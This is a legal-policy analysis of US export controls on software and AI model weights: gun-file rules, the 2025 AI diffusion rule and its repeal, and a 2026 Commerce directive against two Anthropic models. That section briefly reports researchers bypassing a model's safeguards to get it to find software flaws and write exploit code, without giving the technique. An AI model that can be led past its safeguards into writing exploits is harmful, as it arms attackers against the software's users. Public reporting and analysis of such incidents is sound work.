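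New Jersey went further than BIS could by restricting transfers between Americans, which the EAR do not cover. In 2018 the state made it a crime to distribute gun-printing code to anyone except licensed gun makers, according to the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology. The Third Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed and declined in April 2026 to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Even if the Supreme Court took the case and the company won, the justices might only send it back to a lower court, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

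The Third Circuit's test in the New Jersey case helps BIS, because ready-to-run G-code is among the most functional kinds of code. But the case does not decide whether § 734.7(c) is valid.

### Software controls that exempt published copies

BIS wrote no such clause for two other controls on sensitive software, so the ordinary exclusion for published software in the eCFR text of § 734.7 applies to both.

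One of these controls concerned artificial intelligence. On January 6, 2020, less than three weeks before the gun rule, BIS began to require a licence to export certain software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, to any country except Canada. The software had to be specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used to recognise images. It also had to do four things:

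- give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, in the imagery;
- adjust the marked examples to a common scale, colour and rotation;
- train the network on those examples;
- use the trained network to find similar objects in other imagery.

A program that did only three of these things was outside the entry, so the entry did not cover many ordinary tools for training image models, including any without the graphical interface.

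BIS put the software in ECCN 0D521, a temporary class for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. A listing expires after a year unless BIS renews it, as it did for this one in January 2021 and January 2022. Listings normally last no more than three years, but BIS can extend one further if it finds that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. Without such an extension or a permanent entry, the software reverts to EAR99.

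The other control covers tools for breaking into computers. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control products that create, deliver or direct "intrusion software". Intrusion software is, roughly, code that gets past a device's defences to take data or change how a program runs. BIS proposed a US version of the control in May 2015.

Security researchers and technology companies objected strongly. They often need to send working attack code to a foreign software maker to prove that its product has a flaw, and they feared needing a licence each time. A multinational company might have needed a licence to discuss a flaw with its own foreign staff. BIS did not adopt the proposal. The United States went back to the Wassenaar group, which agreed in 2017 to exempt technology exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to attacks.

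BIS issued a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. Its licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, allows most exports but sets tighter limits for many foreign government customers. Published tools stayed outside the EAR under both the 2015 proposal and the 2021 rule. Anyone could therefore post a hacking tool for a foreign security service to download, even though a US company might need a licence to sell that service a similar private tool.

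Attack tools are at least as functional as gun files, so function alone cannot explain why BIS still controls gun files after publication but not attack tools. One reason is probably that defenders use public attack tools to test their own networks, so a control on publication would have hurt defenders as well as attackers. Another is that the State Department already claimed power over the publication of gun files when BIS took them over, so BIS was preserving an existing restriction. For attack tools, BIS would have had to create a new restriction against the opposition of much of the computer industry.

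## How did the 2025 AI diffusion framework treat open-weight models?

The geospatial entry covered one narrow kind of AI software. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further by controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful AI models. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI diffusion rule, created this control and also limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The control applied only to weights that developers kept private, so a developer could still publish a model of any size without a licence. BIS also exempted many private models that were built on published ones or took less computing power to train than the best published ones. BIS never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026, but no other US export regulation has dealt with open-weight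 models in such detail.

### The control on closed weights

The new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, meaning any values the model learns in training, including its weights. The E in 4E091 marks the entry as technology rather than software, which is marked with a D. BIS therefore treated weights as a kind of information, although elsewhere in the same document it described AI models as software programs.

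An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. BIS counted the operations in the main training run and in any later training, but not those used to collect and prepare the data. In its simple example, each piece of training data takes six operations per parameter, two to run the data through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. For a language model, a piece of data is a token, which is a word or part of one. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough for the model to fall under the control.

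BIS chose this measure to estimate what a model can do, because models generally perform better with more training computation. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so they could tell in advance whether they would need licences for the finished model. BIS accepted that better measures might appear.

Many developers train new models partly on text that an older model has written. If more than 10 percent of a new model's training operations used unpublished text from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent on writing that text to the new model's count. If the weights of the model that wrote the text were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it too.

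Suppose a company trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, half of them on private text from a closed model. If the closed model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and 10²⁴ to write the text, the total would be 1.21 × 10²⁶, and the new model would need a licence. If an open-weight model had written the text instead, the total would be 4.1 × 10²⁵. This gave developers a modest reason to train on text from open-weight models rather than closed ones.

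An exporter needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, even Canada. BIS would normally refuse if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed allies, which included Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies from the listed places receive the weights at home, and store them in most other countries if the site met certain security standards. The exception did not cover storage in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

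A US company could therefore store its best model in its own secure data centre in Brazil, but it needed a licence to give that model to a Brazilian company, and BIS would probably have refused the licence. The rule also let companies from the listed places share controlled weights with their permanent foreign employees without a deemed-export licence.

BIS extended the control to weights that foreign companies produced outside the United States, if they trained the model on advanced chips subject to the EAR. Many advanced chips are subject to the EAR wherever they are made, because their makers rely on US technology. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model above the threshold on these chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to its own office in Kenya. Doing some final training on other chips would not have exempted the weights.

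BIS also warned US cloud companies about customers with parent companies outside the listed places. A cloud company that helped such a customer train a model above the threshold was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights.

The rule placed no new restrictions on access to hosted models. BIS expected people around the world to keep using the most advanced models through apps and APIs while the weights stayed at secure sites. Commerce's June 2026 directive to Anthropic did nearly the opposite by restricting foreigners' access to models whose weights had not moved.

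### Published weights and fine-tuned versions

Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 excluded model weights that were "published" under the ordinary definition in § 734.7(a). BIS described this as its general practice, and § 734.7 would probably have excluded such weights anyway, but the note removed some doubt.

A US company that had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to send it privately to a hospital group in India, and BIS would normally have refused it. Under the exemption, the company could have posted the weights without a licence for anyone to download, including the hospitals and every foreign military. BIS had some reason to think this would seldom happen, because weights at that level cost a great deal to produce and BIS believed that the developers of the most advanced closed models guarded them closely. Developers would keep these models private out of commercial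 interest, not because the regulation required it.

Note 1 also exempted private models made by fine-tuning a published model, which means training it further. A company might do this to adapt a general model to legal work or to a language it handles badly. The exemption had a limit, but BIS gave two figures for the fixed part of it. The figure is 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the preamble, which explains the rule, and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in Note 1. The note is the better authority because it was part of the regulation.

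Under the note, the extra training could use up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The reference figure, here called R, came from Note 2. It was roughly the number of operations that a developer would need to match the best published model, using the most efficient published methods. As a formula:

allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 0.25 × R

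The two amounts are equal when R is 10²⁶. The fixed allowance applied below that point, and above it the allowance grew with the best public model.

In January 2025 the allowance would rarely have mattered, because at its fixed level it helped only people who started from a published model trained with more than 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time. A company fine-tuning it would have needed another 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations to reach the threshold of 10²⁶, more than twice the fixed allowance. With less training, the model would have stayed below the threshold and needed no exemption.

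The allowance would have become useful as public models grew. Suppose the best published model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and nobody could use published methods to match it with fewer. R would be 2 × 10²⁶, and the allowance would be a quarter of that, 5 × 10²⁵.

| Model | Total operations | Controlled under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| The published model | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | No, because it is published |
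| A private version with 4 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | No, because the extra training is within the allowance |
| A private version with 6 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| A separate closed model | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No, because it is below R |
| A larger separate closed model | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The first private version and the larger closed model took the same amount of computation, but only the closed model was subject to export controls. BIS could justify the difference because anyone could download most of what went into the private version.

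The private versions were not published, however, so the exemption freed them only from ECCN 4E091 and not from the rest of the EAR.

The allowance also seems to have reset with each publication. If one company used 4 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the public model and published the result, a second company could apparently use as many again to improve that version privately. A group that published every generation of a model might therefore have kept improving it indefinitely without needing a licence.

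### How a stronger public model raised the bar

Note 2 also exempted any closed model trained with fewer than R operations, even one above the original threshold, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg pointed out at the time. The effective threshold was therefore 10²⁶ or R, whichever was higher.

If someone had published a model that raised R from 2 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶, the entry would no longer have covered either of the controlled models in the table, and the fine-tuning allowance would have risen to 7.5 × 10²⁵. BIS reasoned that a hostile government would have no incentive to steal a closed model when it could download a better one.

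Any published model counted, whatever its country of origin, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the US controls on American closed models by releasing a strong enough model of its own. This would have been sensible, since controlling a weaker American model would have reduced its developer's sales without denying China anything. But the scope of a US regulation then depended partly on decisions made in other countries.

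R was the number of operations that other developers would need to match the best public model, which could differ from the number its own developer had used. For example, a laboratory might use efficient secret methods to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, then publish it. If other developers needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to match it by published methods, R would be 1.5 × 10²⁶. Later improvements in published methods were not supposed to lower R, so a developer whose model had become exempt would not lose the exemption when training required fewer operations.

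This exemption had a flaw. BIS's preamble said it covered closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but Note 2 compared amounts of computation, and BIS observed that closed developers had private methods that got more capability from the same computation. A closed model could therefore have been clearly better than every public model and still have fallen below R. BIS could have avoided this by comparing benchmark scores directly, though developers might then have had an incentive to make their models score badly.

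Developers would also have struggled to calculate R themselves, because the note referred to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" without naming any. They could rely on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the government's AI Safety Institute, if those bodies published any. Otherwise they could ask BIS to classify the model.

### Why BIS exempted open weights

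BIS was especially worried about copying. Anyone can store and send weights with ordinary computers, and the government would struggle to stop them from spreading if a single set leaked. People who hold the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers add to stop a model from helping with, for example, biological weapons. All of this applies at least as strongly to published weights, so BIS needed other reasons to exempt them. The reasons it gave were mostly about the state of the technology in January 2025.

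At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS and other agencies judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. BIS also believed that a control on models below the threshold would not work, because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. It thought the next generation of models would pose the greater danger.

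BIS also saw benefits in open weights. Small research groups could study the safety of open models and develop defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that the leading laboratories lacked the expertise to make, and BIS said such companies had used open weights to produce many of the best translation applications. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for risks. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the dangers.

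These reasons are practical, and they could support the opposite policy if the facts changed. In explaining the exemption, BIS did not argue that the First Amendment protected the publication of weights or that the agency lacked the power to control them. A later administration could therefore have ended the exemption without contradicting anything BIS had said about the law, although it would have had to amend the regulation and might have faced a court challenge.

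BIS relied partly on *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA is a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on communications and internet policy. President Biden had requested the report in his 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA assessed how much risk open weights add beyond the risk from closed models and existing tools such as search engines. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

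BIS adopted much the same position. It cited the report both when it exempted open weights and when it promised that the government would keep monitoring the risks and consider responding if they grew. But BIS did not set a test for ending the exemption. Publishing a model trained with well over 10²⁶ operations would not have automatically triggered a control, and under Note 2 it would probably have loosened the control on closed models.

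As of December 2026, it is uncertain whether any open-weight model has been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers do not always disclose how much computation they use, and outside estimates depend on assumptions about model size and the amount of training data. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which reduces the number of operations needed for training. A model that used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, even if it had a trillion parameters in total.

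A model of this kind might still be very capable, so the absence of an open model above 10²⁶ operations was weaker reassurance than it seemed. It would be weaker now, because developers have found ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. A regulator could better judge whether the balance of risks had changed by testing what the best open models can do.

### Why BIS left agent code alone

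BIS did not create a matching entry for software or discuss agent code separately, but its reasoning about the other parts of an AI system also covers agent code. BIS argued that a hostile country that obtained a model's architecture (the design of its calculations) or its "ancillary code" could not use the model without the weights. The country could not easily train new weights either, because that would take thousands of advanced chips, which BIS also controlled. BIS added that developers had often already published the basic designs and supporting code, and that others could work out the rest more easily than they could train a new model.

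This was a good reason to focus on weights if the aim was to keep a particular closed model out of foreign hands. The Darwin Gödel Machine's public code, for instance, does not give anyone the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The argument is weaker for agent code that can work with many models, because someone in China can download the code, connect it to an open-weight model and run both without obtaining anything that BIS controlled under the rule.

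The rule's measure of computation also did not capture the improvement that such code can bring. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agents without changing any weights. It used a great deal of computation to run a model and test the results, but none of that was training, so none of it would have counted under ECCN 4E091, and the measure would have been the same for the first agent and the best one.

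If an agent trained a successor model, however, that training would have counted, because BIS counted all later training. But if the agent worked with published weights, the fine-tuning allowance would have applied, and the developer would not have had to count the original model's training when the agent wrote its own training data. The rule would therefore have affected self-improvement much sooner with closed weights than with open ones.

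BIS warned that people with direct access to advanced weights might develop agents that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. It tried to prevent this by controlling the model and the chips, but did not control the program that connects the model to its tools.

### The objections

Most of the opposition concerned chips. The rule let companies in the listed allied countries buy advanced chips fairly freely and kept the existing strict limits on China. Each country in between got an allocation for 2025 to 2027 equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, although approved data centres could obtain more.

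Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes protests against the framework from industry and US partners and allies. The list of favoured countries helps explain them, because it included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Companies from Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, therefore faced limits that companies from Spain did not. The same list determined who could receive closed weights without a licence.

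The Trump administration took up these complaints. In May 2025 BIS said that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged diplomatic relations, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. None of these objections concerned the exemption for open weights. If anything, the administration's objection to burdening companies gave it less reason to extend the control to published models.

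The investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) criticized the control on weights as an attempt to "police mathematical weights" on servers around the world. The control would indeed have been hard to enforce, particularly for models that foreign companies trained abroad. But only a few developers could afford to train a model above the threshold, and most of them already had strong commercial reasons to protect their weights. BIS would have had far more trouble enforcing a control on open weights, which any user can copy and pass on.

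### Non-enforcement and repeal

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

The announcement did not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce published two versions of its press release, one saying it had "announced" the rescission and the other saying it had "initiated" it. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026. The regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) quoted an official plan to rescind only "portions" of the diffusion rule and issue a simpler framework. BIS withdrew the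 replacement about two weeks later, according to the blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress and GAO before it takes effect, so that Congress has a chance to reject it. Commerce replied that the announcement was only a first step towards repeal, and that it told the public how the department would use its enforcement discretion.

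In May 2026 GAO partly disagreed. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), it concluded that the planned repeal was not yet final, but that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule and should have gone to Congress. GAO distinguished the non-enforcement decision from a 2023 policy under which the Education Department temporarily eased the penalties for missed student loan payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and interest continued to build up, whereas Commerce had suspended the diffusion rule's obligations for everyone and was acting as if the rule no longer existed.

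GAO also confirmed that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. ECCN 4E091 therefore remained on the Commerce Control List, and a company that exported closed weights above the threshold without a licence was relying on a promise that the rule would not be enforced. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge the risk for themselves. GAO has no power to order BIS to enforce the rule.

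The uncertainty ended on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule in the same document that limited remote access to advanced chips. BIS deleted ECCN 4E091 and, according to Gayed, also removed the related control on foreign-made weights, the worldwide licence requirement, the warning to cloud companies and the definition of model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few parts of the diffusion rule, but these concern chips. The repeal took effect immediately, although BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

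Published weights were outside the EAR before the diffusion rule and remain so after its repeal, because § 734.7 excludes them. The repeal made more difference to closed weights, which no longer have their own entry on the Commerce Control List and are probably EAR99 unless another control applies, such as an is-informed letter to a particular company. Without ECCN 4E091, the EAR also no longer expressly classify weights as technology, so exporters must again use the general definitions to decide how to classify them.

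## Can the government stop software before it is published?

Unpublished software in the United States is subject to the EAR, and posting it publicly normally removes it from their scope. Commerce could therefore impose a licence requirement on a new model or agent before its developer publishes it. No court has decided whether such a requirement can stop publication. The nearest test came in June 2026, when Commerce used an is-informed letter to restrict two Anthropic models. Both ran only on hosted servers, so the dispute was about whether using a model counts as exporting it. But the letter showed that Commerce can act quickly against a single developer.

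### Is the first posting an export?

The exclusion in § 734.7 covers software that "has been made available to the public" (eCFR). Read strictly, this leaves a new agent subject to the EAR while a developer in Seattle is uploading it, because nobody else can get it yet. If the server is in Virginia, the upload stays in the country, and the agent is already public when someone in Beijing downloads it. But if the server is in Ireland, the developer is sending unpublished software abroad, which would ordinarily be an export.

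Official guidance closes most of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Questions and Answers* (2011) considers a researcher who wants to send a paper to a foreign journal, on a subject that needs a licence for every country except Canada. BIS replied that the researcher did not need one, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Another answer said that scientists at government-owned laboratories whose work did not count as fundamental research needed a licence or an exception to share unpublished results with foreigners, "except to publish or otherwise make the information public". On that reasoning, the server's location in Ireland does not make a licence necessary.

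The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed those answers from the regulations in 2016, but the preamble to its new definitions supports the same conclusion. A commenter observed that people could apparently free controlled technology from the EAR just by publishing it. BIS confirmed that published items are outside the EAR and did not add a requirement to get permission first. Thirty commenters also objected to a State Department proposal for weapons data that would not have counted material as public if it was released without government authorisation. BIS noted that its own definition had no such provision.

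In 1996 Commerce adopted a special rule that expressly defined making encryption code available online as an export, which is further evidence that the ordinary rules did not already do so. A developer therefore probably does not need a licence to post other software for the first time, even if the software is on the Commerce Control List. This conclusion depends on guidance and inference because § 734.7 does not directly address the moment of posting.

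### Licence requirements before posting

Software can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. In its *EAR Definitions FAQs*, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells a thesis author to check whether the unpublished thesis needs a licence. If it doesn't, the author can send it abroad under the designation "No License Required". Most unpublished agent code can probably be sent abroad the same way.

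The position changes if the software is on the control list, or if BIS has named it in a letter.

| Software | Private transfer abroad | First public posting | After posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR99, with no special restriction | Usually no licence | No licence | Outside the EAR |
| On the control list under an ordinary entry | May need a licence, depending on the destination | Probably no licence | Outside the EAR |
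| Named in an is-informed letter | Needs a licence if the letter covers the transfer | Untested | Outside the EAR on the wording of § 734.7 |
| Gun files under § 734.7(c) | Usually needs a licence | Needs a licence | Still controlled |

BIS can send an is-informed letter without first issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to particular recipients in China, often before issuing a broader public rule. The June 2026 letter instead applied to every foreign person.

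### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

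At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It immediately required the company to have a licence to send either model abroad, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the requirement was to last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

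David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled a cyber weapon. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

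Lutnick partly relented on June 26 with a second letter that exempted certain trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions. The letter left Fable 5, the model with stronger safeguards, under the full restriction.

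On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), expressly covered deemed exports. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

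The withdrawal came with conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. Commerce therefore gained some influence over Anthropic's later releases without writing a rule.

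### The authorities Commerce cited

Commerce relied on § 744.22 of the EAR and on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA. Neither fits the letter well.

Under § 744.22(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for "specific exports" of an item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will use it. The countries include China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The section defines the relevant users as intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, and the relevant uses as work on military items that supports those organisations. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement under this section can be close to a ban.

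Commerce applied the section to every foreign person, regardless of country or use, so it covers a Canadian programmer in Toronto as well as the GRU. Commerce's best defence is that a user anywhere can pass on what a model produces, and that a model good at finding software flaws would be valuable to intelligence services such as the GRU. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports provide a factual basis for the risk, but finds no precedent for using that risk to justify such a broad requirement. The phrase "specific exports" also suggests that BIS should identify particular transactions.

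The other authority, § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology, expressly including informing a person that a licence is required. But these controls apply to technology that the government has "identified" through an interagency process. In that process, the government must consider foreign development of the technology, the likely effect of controls on US development, and whether controls would limit the technology's spread. It must also allow public notice and comment.

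Two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed this process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Under Secretary Kessler told another House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because is-informed letters do not need the sign-off that licences do (S&P Global, 2026). This does not explain how Commerce met the condition in § 4817, though it may be a good answer for § 744.22. Commerce could argue that interim controls are meant for cases too urgent for the full process, but the statute seems to apply them only after identification.

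Another limit in ECRA could matter more to a developer who wants to publish. Section 4817(b)(4) bars Commerce from using this power over technology described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), the sanctions provision that protects "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay treats the EAR as lacking that protection. They generally do, but Congress included it in the particular statute that Commerce cited.

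The scope of the protection is uncertain. The protection excludes some material that the government controls for national security, and courts have not settled whether code or weights are informational materials. The essay describes the Treasury's version as covering materials that already exist. Finished source code would meet that condition more easily than a reply a model has not yet written, so the argument is probably stronger for a developer about to post code than it was for Anthropic. The argument would not affect a letter that relied only on § 744.22.

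### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter covered both sending the models out of the country and releasing them to foreign persons. If the user is in Toronto, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic had sent something controlled to Canada. If the user is a Canadian in San Francisco, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic had released technology or source code to them.

Commerce's case is strongest for the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. Letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic inspect them probably counts as a release. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so this theory covers some employees and almost no customers. Rozenshtein points out that applying it could also keep foreign researchers from working on the safeguards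 that worried the government.

For customers, Commerce can use Rozenshtein's suggestion that a reply could count as technology, for instance if it helped someone develop a controlled hacking tool. That would justify blocking only the dangerous replies, unless the filters were so unreliable that the only sure way to stop those replies was to block every reply. The legal case for a total ban therefore depends partly on the disputed facts about the bypass.

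Commerce can also cite distillation, which is a serious policy concern but fits the regulations poorly, because an ordinary user who asks for a summary of a contract learns nothing about the weights. BIS's earlier opinions on cloud software also weaken Commerce's argument, as does the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover remote access.

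The Harvard Law Review essay also objects to the argument from replies because the letter named the two models but did not mention particular replies or any controlled items they might help someone build. The essay adds that access to replies that do not yet exist is only potential access, which BIS does not count as a release. This last objection seems weaker, because a company that answers millions of prompts can expect some replies to contain controlled information, and each reply exists by the time the user reads it.

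Under the current regulations, ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not an export. A particular reply could be an export, and giving a foreign employee access to the weights probably is one. Commerce might have had a stronger legal position if it had restricted such replies and access to the weights separately. It could also have tried to control the weights through ECCN 4E091, which was still in the regulations, but it had promised not to enforce that entry.

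The essay concludes that Treasury action under sanctions law, which already restricts some cloud services to Russia, would have had an even weaker legal basis, partly because that law protects informational materials.

### Was Fable 5 already published?

The same essay suggests that § 734.7 gave Anthropic a "plausible out" because it excludes widely disseminated software. This is unconvincing for the models themselves, because the number of users does not matter under § 734.7. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but none of them could download its weights or pass on a copy.

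Anthropic's best textual argument would be that § 734.7 treats information as published when anyone who wants it can subscribe to it. But subscribers to Fable 5 received only the model's replies. A subscription publishes only what subscribers receive, just as a magazine subscription publishes the articles but not the editor's notes. Mythos 5 was even further from publication, since only selected partners could use it.

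The exclusion could cover some of Fable 5's replies. If the model repeated a published description of a software flaw, that information was already outside the EAR. A new exploit written for one customer would not be public unless someone posted it. Anthropic's claim that the flaws were already known therefore had some legal relevance, but it could not exempt the whole service.

If Anthropic had posted the weights of Fable 5 on June 9 and allowed anyone to redistribute them, it would have had a strong defence, because section 744.22 covers only items subject to the EAR and published weights are not. But Commerce would have had more reason for concern, because users can run a downloaded model without the developer's filters and Anthropic would have lost control of the safeguards.

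### The Legion LegalTech suit and what followed

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Its software depended on models from Anthropic, which was not a party to the suit, and some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek an order blocking it in the meantime.

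Lutnick withdrew the directive a week later, and apparently no court has published a ruling on whether it was lawful. The withdrawal gave Legion most of what it wanted and probably made the case moot, meaning the court no longer had a live dispute to decide. Legion could have argued that the government should not escape review by stopping just after someone sues, especially since Lutnick had left open the possibility of a new requirement. But it would have needed to persuade the court that it was likely to suffer the same harm again.

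A short-lived letter is hard to challenge in court. Anthropic lost its two best models for about 18 days, which can hurt a business but is usually too short for a court to reach a final judgment. The company also had reasons to negotiate, because it wanted the models back quickly and had other disputes with the government.

Commerce does not appear to have published a rule requiring licences for AI models since then. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 to set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on model releases, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Thomas and colleagues reported that OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's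 request.

Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead define the models it was worried about and put them in the control list's temporary class, which it had used for geospatial software. That would at least tell every developer what the limits were. In July, Rasser (2026) observed in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government still had no standard process for judging these risks or choosing a proportionate response. BIS does not normally make its letters public, so other developers may have received them too.

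### A letter to a developer about to publish

Suppose a company in Seattle plans to post the weights of a new model on Monday, together with agent code that can improve itself. On Friday it receives a letter like Anthropic's. The letter could immediately stop the company from sending the unpublished files to a tester in London or a cloud provider in Ireland, which would be ordinary exports. It could also stop the company from showing the weights or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, which would be a deemed export. Commerce would therefore avoid the main weakness of its case against Anthropic.

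It is less clear whether the letter could stop the posting. Commerce would argue that the files were still subject to the EAR when the requirement took effect, and that posting them would deliver them to every military-intelligence service in the world. A company should not be able to escape a licence requirement by doing what requires the licence.

The company could reply that § 734.7 keeps only certain encryption software and gun files under control after publication, with no exception for items named in letters. BIS has accepted that publication takes even an item on the control list outside the EAR, so a private letter should not have a greater effect than a public entry. The wording of § 734.7 favours the company. A letter that stopped publication would also look much more like a prior restraint than one that restricted a hosted service.

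Few companies would want to test this argument by posting the files, because they could face criminal penalties if they were wrong and could not undo the release. The letter might therefore prevent publication even if it was unlawful, at least until a court ruled. A company that challenged the letter in court before posting would be safer but would lose time, and a rival might publish something similar first.

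Commerce might instead rely on its power over the activities of US persons, which applies even when the software is public. But that power is much better suited to regulating a private contract with a foreign military-intelligence service than a public post.

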